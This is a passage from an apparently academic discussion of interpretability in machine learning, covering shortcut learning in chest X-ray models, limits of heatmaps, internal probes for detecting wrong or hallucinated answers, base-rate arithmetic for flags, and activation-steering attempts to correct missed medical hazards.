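Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, report that another reason to look inside a model is to help establish whether it merely follows spurious correlations. In a separate reply to Sullivan, they argue that we cannot assess the link without knowing something about how the model works. Sullivan had compared a network's hidden details to the part of a climate model that calculates factorials (such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). A climate scientist can ignore how the computer does this, as long as the result is correct. Räz and Beisbart answer that the scientist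 knows what a factorial is, but nobody has a comparable description of the function a trained network computes. The network may have been right on every test so far because it relies on a feature that will cause errors elsewhere.

Sullivan's melanoma example of a strong link shows why this matters. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists surgical skin markings among the cues that image classifiers have wrongly learned to use. If a network relied on a surgeon's ink, what doctors know about moles would be evidence about a feature the network was not using.

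Sullivan accepts part of this. Sullivan agrees that we would learn very little from a model if we knew only its inputs and outputs, and that saliency maps are useful for catching a network that distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Räz and Beisbart accept that an opaque network can reveal correlations worth investigating. The two sides disagree largely about how much we need to know about a model before we can use it to explain something, and Beisbart continues the debate in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025). The asthma case supports both sides, because Sullivan is right that the reason for the error was outside the model, but the researchers would not have known to ask doctors about asthma if they had been unable to read the rule.

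### Chest drains and other shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. A well-known example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors often insert to treat pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space around the lung. A model can do well on hospital X-rays by detecting the drain, but it will be least useful for patients whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed yet.

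In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network that had an AUROC of 0.940 for collapsed lungs on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. They looked for the same problem in MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, by attaching 17 probes at successive depths of the part that processes images. The last probe, which made the diagnosis, had an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap.

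MedCLIP may still rely heavily on drains. The test set contained more than 10,000 images labelled as showing a drain but no collapsed lung. When patients with and without a collapsed lung both have drains, a drain cannot distinguish them, so even a model that relied heavily on drains might show little advantage on such images. The drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung were also unreliable, because another network had produced them. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images themselves and found a drain in three that were labelled "no drain".

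The probes at different depths are also hard to interpret. Their confidence that an image showed a collapsed lung rose sharply in the last few blocks of the network. Earlier research had found a similar late rise when networks learned an artificial shortcut confined to one spot, such as a red square added to the image. Pedersen and colleagues treat the late rise as a sign that the model uses chest drains. But a collapsed lung also occupies one part of the image, so the disease itself might produce the same rise.

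Some of their clearest findings came from looking at the data. They found a plain grey image, patients with conflicting records of their sex, and a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

Sometimes inspection does reveal the cue. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) ranked the concepts a model relied on to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the top concepts was "wiring", which was active for images with pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. The ranking is a useful diagnostic, but it takes medical knowledge to see that wiring is a shortcut. The wires show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill, and are not evidence of the illness itself, as a shadow on the lung would be.

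Other shortcuts are harder to recognize. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* notes that networks can use cues not obvious to people, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, hospital workflows and the mix of patients among the possible sources of shortcuts. A researcher may therefore be able to show that part of an image affects the model's output without knowing which feature there the model is using.

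### What a heatmap cannot answer

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 studies of models that analyse tissue slides. They found that researchers mostly use explanation methods to make images such as saliency maps and other heatmaps. They argue that a heatmap can show which parts of a slide a model relied on, but not whether its reasoning is correct.

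People often confuse two properties that an explanation can have. It has "causal validity" if changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and "causability" if it helps a pathologist form a medically meaningful understanding of the causes. For example, a heatmap for a prediction of collapsed lung might highlight a chest drain. This explanation could have causal validity, since covering the drain may change the prediction, but lack causability, since the drain did not make the lung collapse.

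Innani and colleagues recommend three further checks: cover the highlighted region and see whether the prediction changes, test whether the model responds to concepts that doctors use, and see whether the explanations stay the same across hospitals and scanners. The last check would catch a model that relies on one hospital's scanner. It might not catch one that relies on drains or other signs of standard medical practice, since these can appear in other hospitals' images too.

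Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, recommend comparing several explanation methods and regard agreement between them as stronger evidence. But they warn that all the methods may give the same wrong explanation, so they want researchers to check first that each method gives consistent results on related cases.

One alternative is to put less effort into explaining outputs and more into checking them. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that qualified experts verify a system's predictions against established knowledge and real-world outcomes. The asthma rule shows why experts need both checks. Outcomes alone would have supported the rule, because patients with asthma did die less often, even though it contradicted what doctors know about asthma. Schuster and Boge add that even if extensive testing reduces the need to understand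 a model, it is unclear how many tests, and how varied, would be enough.

### Five sources of error

Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish explanations of how a model used its input from explanations that also cover how training data and background knowledge produced the model. Suppose a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A heatmap of the turtle explains only how the model used the image. The people responsible would also want to know how training data and background knowledge produced the model, because that may suggest where else the system will make this mistake and how to fix it.

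The table divides the possible sources further. For each one, it gives an example, what inspecting the model could show, and what someone would have to find out another way.

| Source | Example | What inspection could show | What it leaves to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A nurse types a heart rate of 72 instead of 172 | Whether the input resembles the training cases | The patient's real heart rate |
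| Training data | Drains are more common in images of collapsed lungs | That the model relies on drains | That a drain is a treatment |
| Objective | Training treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad | That the model rarely reports the illness | How much worse it is to miss one |
| Label | Cost of care stands in for need | That the model predicts costs | That equally ill patients differ in cost |
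| Setting of use | A hospital uses predicted deaths to decide whom to admit | That asthma lowers the predicted risk | What happens to patients sent home |

Inspection alone comes close to revealing only some input errors. Innani and colleagues describe how researchers can use a model's internal representations to compare a new case with the training cases. If no training case is similar, the prediction is suspect. If the nearest training cases have conflicting labels, the model has probably not learned this kind of case well. Such checks could flag a skull X-ray among chest X-rays, but they would probably miss the mistyped heart rate, because 72 is an ordinary value. They also show only that the model may be wrong.

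An objective can cause errors even when the data and labels are accurate. In one of the test sets that Pedersen and colleagues used, only 82 of 21,770 images were labeled as showing a collapsed lung. A model that called every image negative would be right 99.6% of the time and miss all 82. If training rewards only the share of correct answers, that model is close to the best possible. Inspecting it would reveal that it ignores the images, but someone has to decide that missing a collapsed lung matters more than a false alarm.

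The five sources of error overlap, and the asthma case could belong to several. Caruana and colleagues list three ways to repair the neural network. One could retrain it on data that leaves out the patients with asthma, remove asthma from its inputs, or change the labels so that those patients count as having died, to reflect the care they needed. A hospital could also leave the model alone and stop using it for admissions. Where we locate the source of an error therefore depends partly on what people are able and willing to change. The choice is still not arbitrary, because the repairs have different effects. Changing the labels, as Caruana and colleagues point out, confuses needing intensive care with dying.

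### When the explanation is social

The table's example of a misleading label comes from an algorithm that US hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients, a finding that Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) discuss in *Beyond Model Interpretability*. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its developers treated this as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

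Smart and Kasirzadeh argue that an account of the model alone would emphasize the importance of cost but not show why cost was misleading. Showing that requires a "socio-structural" explanation, which in this case describes how unequal access to care and underinvestment in Black communities had lowered spending on Black patients, even though they were no healthier than other patients.

An example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrates the idea. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A. The quality of her exam does not fully explain her grade, because the teacher's rule allowed only one A, however many students wrote excellent exams. To get it, Mary had to write the best one. Similarly, a patient's score depends on more than the patient's health and the model's arithmetic, since institutions have already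 affected what the recorded costs mean.

This is a convincing account of why the hospital algorithm harmed Black patients in particular. But Smart and Kasirzadeh say that such explanations are not always useful or applicable. A history of unequal care, for example, would not help explain why a calculator fails to carry a digit. They also say that producing good explanations of this kind takes considerable sociological expertise.

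Even in the hospital case, the social explanation is incomplete without the technical one. In the same unequal society, an algorithm that predicted the number of a patient's uncontrolled illnesses instead of the cost of care might show much less bias, provided that doctors diagnosed those illnesses equally well in both groups. The difference between the two algorithms would come from their different labels, because society is the same for both.

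"Unequal access" also covers several possible causes of the $1,800 difference. Black patients might have seen doctors less often, or doctors might have offered them cheaper treatment for the same illness. Changing the label could improve the scores in either case, but a hospital would have to find out which was happening to remove the inequality itself.

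## Can internal signals show that an answer is wrong?

Researchers had to learn how hospitals treat asthma to explain why the asthma rule was dangerous. But a doctor using a model's predictions or a patient reading a chatbot's advice may need much less than an explanation if they only want to know when to distrust an answer. Published error rates don't tell them this, because they give the same figure for all answers. A signal from inside the model might separate doubtful answers from sound ones, even if nobody knew what the error was or what had caused it.

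The easiest signal to try is the probability that the model assigns to its own words. *PARALLAX* (2026), a retest of methods for detecting false answers, found this barely better than chance on two benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.51 (0.5 is chance), because models can assign a high probability to a wrong word. Two methods that read the model's activations averaged about 0.88 across twelve models on another benchmark. Five other methods that use internal states were close to chance on every benchmark.

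### Training and testing a correctness probe

A correctness probe is an ordinary probe whose labels record whether the model's answers were right. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained theirs in four steps:

1. They put a trivia question to a model and recorded its activations, *h*, at the last token of the question, before the model had produced any of its answer.
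2. They let the model answer and compared the answer with the known one.
3. After many questions, they averaged the activations for the questions the model got right (μ₁) and for those it got wrong (μ₀).
4. They took the difference, *w* = μ₁ − μ₀, as the "correctness direction".

The score of a new question is

score(*h*) = (*h* − μ)·*w* / |*w*|

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and |*w*| is the length of *w*. Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages of (3, 5) for right answers and (0, 1) for wrong ones. Then *w* is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (1.5, 3). A question with activations (2.5, 3) differs from the midpoint by (1, 0), so its score is (1 × 3 + 0 × 4)/5 = 0.6. The score is positive, so the question lies on the side of those the model got right.

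Other researchers read the activations after the answer. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with a right answer and a wrong one, records the activations at the last token of each answer, and fits a separate probe at every layer. It keeps the layer with the best AUROC on questions set aside for that purpose.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a direction in a model's activations to predict whether its answer would be right. Across six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83 on held-out trivia questions. Without retraining, the same direction predicted whether a model would name the right country for a city, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88. Classifiers trained only on the text of the questions did better on trivia for five of the six models, presumably because some questions are hard for any model, but they reached only 0.66 to 0.71 on cities. The activations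 therefore contain information about the particular model's abilities that the wording of the question does not.

The scores may measure something closer to confidence than to correctness. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" had very low scores. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring right answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers was 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882.

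The trivia probe was also nearly useless on school word problems in mathematics, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60. But activations do contain information about mathematics. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained probes directly on mathematics problems and got AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.85, again before the model had written anything. It then used the probes to send each question to a model that was likely to solve it cheaply. On one benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost, without anyone needing to know what mistakes the cheaper models would have made.

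Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that the signal weakened as the model improved. When they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0% while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76, which means the activations still held much of the information, but in a form that a weighted sum could not pick up. A model that reasons at length can also make or correct mistakes long after the probe reads its activations.

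### Wrong steps in the computation graph

A probe reads a model's state at one point. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) instead used the structure of the whole computation. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems in written steps, and built an attribution graph for each step with the kind of transcoder described earlier. They summarized each graph with statistics, such as how many features were active, how strongly they influenced the output, and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to tell correct steps from incorrect ones using only these statistics.

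The three tasks were evaluating logical expressions, doing arithmetic with several operations, and solving school word problems. A program checked the steps in the first two. For the word problems, a larger language model judged the steps, and the researchers reviewed many of its judgments by hand. The table gives AUROCs for the graph classifier, the best other method tried, and a graph classifier trained on whichever of the other two tasks worked better.

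| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Graph classifier from another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Word problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The arithmetic result is impressive, especially as ordinary probes on the same steps scored only 0.54. But the signs of a wrong step in one task are a poor guide to wrong steps in another. Compared with classifiers trained on a single task, one trained on all three did nearly as well on arithmetic and slightly better on word problems. The method therefore needs examples of each kind of error it is meant to catch. Zhao and colleagues also consider it to require too much computation for routine checking.

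In one case, the researchers traced a flagged step to a specific error. The model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding the remaining 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. This is good evidence that the feature helped cause the mistake, although it is one of only two corrections they report. From the flag alone, a user would have known only that the step was suspect. The researchers needed the expression and the order of operations to see that the model had multiplied too early.

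### A familiar name and an unknown answer

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the most detailed account of an internal signal that goes wrong. The model had no information about the name Michael Batkin, and when Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport he plays, it declined to answer. The attribution graph suggested that declining is the default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a sport, such as chess, apparently at random.

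The same thing can happen without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had declined without any suppression when asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson. Anthropic describes the Karpathy error as a misfire in which the model recognizes the name, which turns off its default refusal, and then makes up something plausible.

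The account is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. But the account still suggests caution about any signal of this kind, because the features respond to whether the name is familiar, and a model can have learned a lot about a person without having learned the fact a user asked for. Anyone who took the features' activity as a sign that the answer was right would have accepted the wrong paper.

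### Does the signal carry over to new questions?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could reveal faulty reasoning even when a model's output looks fine. Testing outputs alone cannot do this for a single answer. They require claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A warning signal must keep working on questions unlike those its developers used to build it.

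Many internal signals do not show that an answer is wrong. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined ReDeEP, a leading detector of hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements. On a benchmark with three tasks, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.73 for the model Llama 2 7B. On the individual tasks, it scored 0.64 for answering questions, 0.58 for summarizing, and 0.40, worse than guessing, for turning structured data into prose. The overall score was higher than any of these because 86% of the answers in the data-to-prose task contained hallucinations, compared with about half of the others. A rule that flagged every answer in that task and no others scored 0.71 on the full benchmark.

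A detector can therefore score well by recognizing the task. Dubanowska and colleagues showed that a simple probe could identify this task perfectly from the activations. When they trained several detectors on this benchmark and tested them on another, the AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truth probes also got worse when statements were reworded only superficially. This happened for every kind of probe, dataset and model in the study, even on questions that the model still answered correctly.

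Some results are better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that in more capable models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical transformations of them and on short questions. In *Social Priors* (2026), a single direction from Qwen3-32B separated unseen true and false statements with AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00 in 15 versions of the model. These tests still used mostly short factual statements. The signals may well work on others like them, but the results give little reason to expect them to work on medical advice.

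### Truth, recall or consensus?

Even a probe that carries over well may be measuring something that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu, because "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in training text. It reaches this wrong answer by the same kind of recall that produces right ones.

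To test the idea, Cheang and colleagues gave two small models 12,293 factual prompts. They sorted the wrong answers into two groups by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. If the predictions changed a lot, the wrong answer depended on something the model associated with the name. Otherwise, the answer was more or less a guess.

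For the Llama model, probes separated guesses from right answers with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but for errors that came from an association, the AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.69. Monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which require no access to the model's internals, identified guesses almost as well as the probes did, with an AUROC of 0.87. The difference between the two groups of errors is partly a result of how they were defined, because the definition depends on the same flow of information that some of the probes read. But interventions on other parts of the model also had similar effects on right answers and association-driven errors. The probes still beat chance on association-driven errors, so the activations contain some information that distinguishes them from right answers.

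A "truth" probe may track what people generally accept rather than what is true. Researchers train these probes on statements whose truth nobody disputes, so "true" and "widely accepted" fit the labels equally well. Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem with a neuron in a translation model. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, nobody can tell from that data whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that its probes probably capture the overlap between accepted belief and fact. Such a probe would not detect the error when a model repeats a popular misconception.

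Researchers can test for particular confusions of this kind. According to Dubanowska and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that an early truth probe failed on statements containing "not". The direction in *Social Priors*, however, perfectly separates true from false among both affirmative and negated statements. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined falsehoods that people in a past era believed. The direction that distinguishes these from other falsehoods was almost at right angles to the truth direction, which is some evidence that the truth probe measures more than whether people have believed a statement. According to the same study, its probe might still be tracking coherence or likelihood.

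### How many flagged answers are wrong?

Suppose a signal works well on the questions at hand. It flags 80% of wrong answers and only 10% of right ones, and the model gets 10% of its answers wrong. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong and the signal flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 right answers. That makes 170 flagged answers, of which 80, or 47%, are wrong. In symbols,

P(wrong | flag) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

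So a flagged answer is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The result depends heavily on how often the model errs in the first place:

| Share of all answers that are wrong | Wrong among flagged answers | Wrong among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

The logical expressions in the study by Zhao and colleagues are an extreme case because only 0.2% of the steps were wrong. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier had to flag 79% of the right ones too. Out of 100,000 steps, it would flag about 190 wrong ones and 79,000 right ones. About 0.24% of the flagged steps would therefore be wrong, barely more than the 0.2% among all steps.

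A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more errors. The truth direction in *Social Priors* typically found 50% of its targets at a 1% false positive rate, and 76% at a 5% rate. If a signal for wrong answers had these rates and 10% of answers were wrong, the stricter threshold would miss half of the errors, and 85% of the answers it flagged would be wrong. The looser threshold would miss about a quarter of the errors, and 63% of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

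### Undercutting and rebutting an answer

Such a flag is a defeater, information that removes or weakens one's reason to believe an output. In *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) recommend that designers build systems that look for defeaters and show them to users. They use the philosophers Pollock and Cruz's distinction between rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that a claim is false, and undercutting defeaters, which weaken the support that other evidence gives the claim.

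One of their examples is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's system had identified the plane as military because an operator had forgotten to reset the system's range, so it had picked up a different aircraft at an Iranian base. If the crew had read the commercial flight schedule correctly, it would have rebutted the claim that the plane was military. A warning about the range setting would have undercut the claim by giving the crew a reason to distrust the identification, without adding any information about the plane.

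An internal flag works like the warning about the range. If the chatbot tells the man with asthma that he can wait, and a correctness probe flags the reply, the flag is a reason to rely less on the reply. A low blood oxygen reading, by contrast, would be evidence that he cannot wait, even if he had never consulted a chatbot.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use a measure from Kotzen, in which the support that evidence *E* gives to a claim *H* is the logarithm of P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*). An undercutting defeater reduces this support. Suppose a model answers "safe to wait" or "not safe", with the error and flag rates from the calculation above, the same for both kinds of patient. If we ignore the flag, "safe to wait" is nine times as likely for a patient who can wait as for one who cannot (90% against 10%). Among flagged replies, the ratio is 90 to 80, or about 1.1, so the flag removes nearly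 all the support the reply had given.

If flagged answers were wrong 89% of the time, as in the last row of the table, a flagged "safe to wait" would be evidence that the patient should not wait. This inference works only because there are two possible answers. Even a perfectly reliable flag on the false claim about Karpathy's paper would not show which papers Karpathy wrote.

Some internal signals can rebut an answer, not merely undercut it. In the triage study by Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, a probe used a model's activations to separate emergencies from other cases. If such a probe indicated an emergency while the model advised waiting, it would be evidence about the patient and would rebut the advice. Whether a signal rebuts or only undercuts an answer depends on whether it correlates with the state of the world or only with the model's mistakes.

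Someone who fully understood the system would still need outside information to tell whether its answers were right. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine an algorithm that flips a coin to choose between a claim and its opposite. A user could understand everything about how it works and still be unable to check its answer without such information.

### Answers without a flag

A user who sees a flag has good reason to check the answer some other way before acting on it. The absence of a flag can also be informative, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp mention a proposal to tell users when a system has found no defeaters. In the worked example, an unflagged answer is wrong 2.4% of the time instead of 10%. Users can rely on that improvement only if someone has measured the signal's hit rate on similar questions, because if the signal is near chance on a new task, the absence of a flag tells them almost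 nothing.

The errors that a signal misses are also unlikely to be a random sample of all errors. For the most popular subjects in the study by Cheang and colleagues, 52% of the Llama model's answers were right, 34% were wrong guesses and 14% were wrong because of an association. The study's AUROCs would roughly allow a signal to flag 10% of the right answers, 80% of the guesses and 30% of the association-driven errors. If a signal flagged answers at those rates, the share of wrong answers would fall from 48% overall to 26% among the unflagged answers, but association-driven errors would rise from 29% of all errors to 59% of the unflagged ones. These errors concern well-known people and places, and readers may also find them the most plausible.

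Internal signals might be better at identifying right answers than wrong ones. In the graphs that Zhao and colleagues studied, most wrong steps looked much like right steps, but some right steps looked unlike any wrong one. A system could report only those steps as probably sound and make no claim about the rest.

The error rate a user can accept in unflagged answers also depends on how serious the errors are. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) defends the view that an algorithm is reliable if its outputs are accurate often enough. The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that a few outrageous errors should count against an algorithm however rare they are. Being wrong 2.4% of the time may not matter much for trivia questions. But if a man is still wheezing after four doses of his inhaler, one unflagged error could be fatal, so he has reason to seek evidence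 about his lungs whether or not the answer is flagged.

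## Who needs the mechanism itself, and does knowing it let them correct errors?

A user may need only a warning, but a developer has to change the model so that it stops making the mistake, and a safety auditor has to judge how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tested. Both need to know what in the model causes its behaviour. The main objection to separating diagnostics from explanations is therefore that, for developers and auditors, a good diagnostic is the explanation.

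According to Williams and colleagues, a mechanistic explanation identifies the components and activities responsible for a model's behavior, and so clarifies how someone might change it. If they are right, a developer who has explained an error should at least know what would correct it.

### Woodward's test

The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causal explanation on this connection. Hempel had required an explanation to show that an event was to be expected. Woodward (1997) also requires it to show how the outcome would have changed under other conditions, and so to answer "what if things had been different" questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), an explanation of why a quantity *E* has the value *e* needs three things on this theory:

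1. A true causal generalization, *E* = *f*(*C*), where *C* is the cause.
2. The actual value of the cause, *C* = *c*, from which *E* = *e* follows.
3. Correct answers from *f* about what *E* would be if someone set *C* to other values.

The third requirement excludes irrelevant facts. A man who takes birth control pills will not become pregnant, but the pills do not explain this, because he would not become pregnant without them either.

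Hitchcock and Woodward require that setting *C* to another value be an intervention, meaning that it affects the outcome only through *C*. In Yavuz's *Lion King* experiment, part of the effect came from disrupting the model in general, and that part is not evidence about what the neurons contribute to answering the question.

Generalizations also hold only over some range. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it stretches, until it breaks. Similarly, the account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 correctly predicts what happens when researchers suppress the features for a final 6, but not for a final 9.

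Some diagnostics pass the test easily. Ana can work out from the bank's formula that another €1,000 of income would have got her the loan. A probe alone does not pass, because it involves no intervention.

The test also shows the limits of the main reply. The causes that explain why the chatbot told the man with asthma to wait are all in the model and the message. But to explain why this advice was wrong, the developer also needs to know the state of his lungs. If his airways had been recovering and he had sent exactly the same message, the model would have given the same reply, and it might have been right.

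A randomized trial can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing how it works. Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation of a mechanism needs. Carl Craver considers even a detailed model of how nerve cells fire to be only a "mechanism sketch", because it does not specify the molecular mechanism that opens and closes channels in the cell membrane. Others think that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) criticizes many studies of AI models for treating the discovery of components that affect a behaviour as a complete explanation, without describing what those components do and how they interact. A developer can probably use a less complete explanation, as long as it correctly predicts the effects of the changes the developer might make.

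### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues tested whether they could correct a model's errors by changing its internal states. They gave two models 400 messages from patients or descriptions of them, and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. The hazards ranged from anaphylaxis to dangerous drug combinations. Physicians had found a hazard in 144 cases and none in the other 256. The models replied in prose, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

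Steerling-8B, a model designed to be interpretable, detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%), and Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 (45%). But a probe trained on Qwen's activations distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call this difference between the probe's performance and Qwen's own a "knowledge-action gap" and tried to close it in four ways.

Steerling calculates an activation for each of 33,732 labelled medical concepts and uses these in producing its output. The first method overrode the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. The other three methods changed Qwen. One used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with hazards and set the top 20 to the level they had when the model detected a hazard, or to twice that level. The last two, which the study calls activation patching and truthfulness separator vector steering,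 both push the activations in a fixed direction:

new *h* = *h* + α·*d*, where *d* = (μ₁ − μ₀) / |μ₁ − μ₀|

Here μ₁ is the average activation for the hazards Qwen detected, μ₀ is the average for those it missed, and α is the strength of the push. The two methods are almost identical except for the layer, 22 for the first and 23 for the second, so they are not really independent tests.

The table shows how many missed hazards each method corrected and how many detected hazards it caused the model to miss. The concept results cover only the cases a physician wrote.

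| Method | Corrected | Disrupted | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 disrupted |
| Concepts set to high but realistic values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | None reported |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 disrupted |
| Activation patching, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | None reported |
| Activation patching, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
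| Separator vector, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 corrected, 7 disrupted |
| Separator vector, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not completed |

Changing the concepts did more harm than good, and changing random concepts had much the same effect. Oddly, setting hazard concepts to *zero* corrected some missed hazards, which suggests that the intervention simply disturbed the model.

The separator vector did best. At α = 10, it raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 of 144 (56%). Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time to test a random direction at this strength. But at α = 5, the vector gained a net 10 detections while a random direction lost 6, so the vector's direction probably matters.

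The published counts do not include the effect of steering on the 256 harmless cases. A change that made Qwen recommend urgent care to everybody would correct all 79 missed hazards and disrupt no correct detections, but it would make the model useless for triage. Some of the gain from the separator vector may therefore come from making Qwen more likely to recommend urgent care whether or not there is a hazard.

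### What the probe may have learned

Basu and colleagues put the gap between the probe and the replies at 53 percentage points, but this compares the probe's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks cases, with the share of hazards that Qwen detected (45%). The probe was right on 385 of the 400 cases (96%) and Qwen's replies were right on 281 (70%), a gap in accuracy of 26 points.

The first count also understated how many hazards Qwen detected. The prompt presented the message as passed on by a care coordinator, so Qwen often wrote about the patient in the third person, as in "contact the patient's healthcare provider", and the program did not recognize such phrases. A refined version counted 105 of the hazards (73%) as detected, including about 40 of the 79 first counted as missed.

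Basu and colleagues argue that this problem does not bias the steering results, because the program read the replies in the same way before and after steering. But if half of the errors were differences in wording, some of the corrections may be only changes in wording. The direction from missed to detected hazards may also partly reflect a difference in how advice is phrased.

A probe could also do quite well just by learning to tell the two sources of cases apart. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, of which 132 contained hazards. The other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 of those contained hazards.

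To see how well, choose one hazard and one harmless case at random. The hazard comes from the physician with probability 132/144 ≈ 0.917, and the harmless case comes from the real messages with probability 188/256 ≈ 0.734. The probe ranks the pair correctly whenever both are true, and has to guess when the two cases come from the same source:

AUROC ≈ (0.917 × 0.734) + ½ × (0.917 × 0.266 + 0.083 × 0.734) ≈ 0.67 + 0.15 ≈ 0.83

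Calling every physician-written case a hazard would also be right for 320 of the 400 cases, without any medical knowledge. By the original count, Qwen's own replies were right less often.

Basu and colleagues report no control for this, such as the probe's AUROC within each source. But their overall AUROC of 0.982 limits how much the source can explain. Pairing each of the 144 hazards with each of the 256 harmless cases gives 36,864 pairs, of which the probe ranked about 660 wrongly. The physician wrote both cases in 8,976 of the pairs. Even if all 660 mistakes were in this group, the probe would have ranked about 92% of the group correctly. This calculation is approximate because the study trained and tested the probe in five rounds. For pairs of real messages, it guarantees only about 70%. The probe must therefore have learned something besides the source, at least for the physician's cases.

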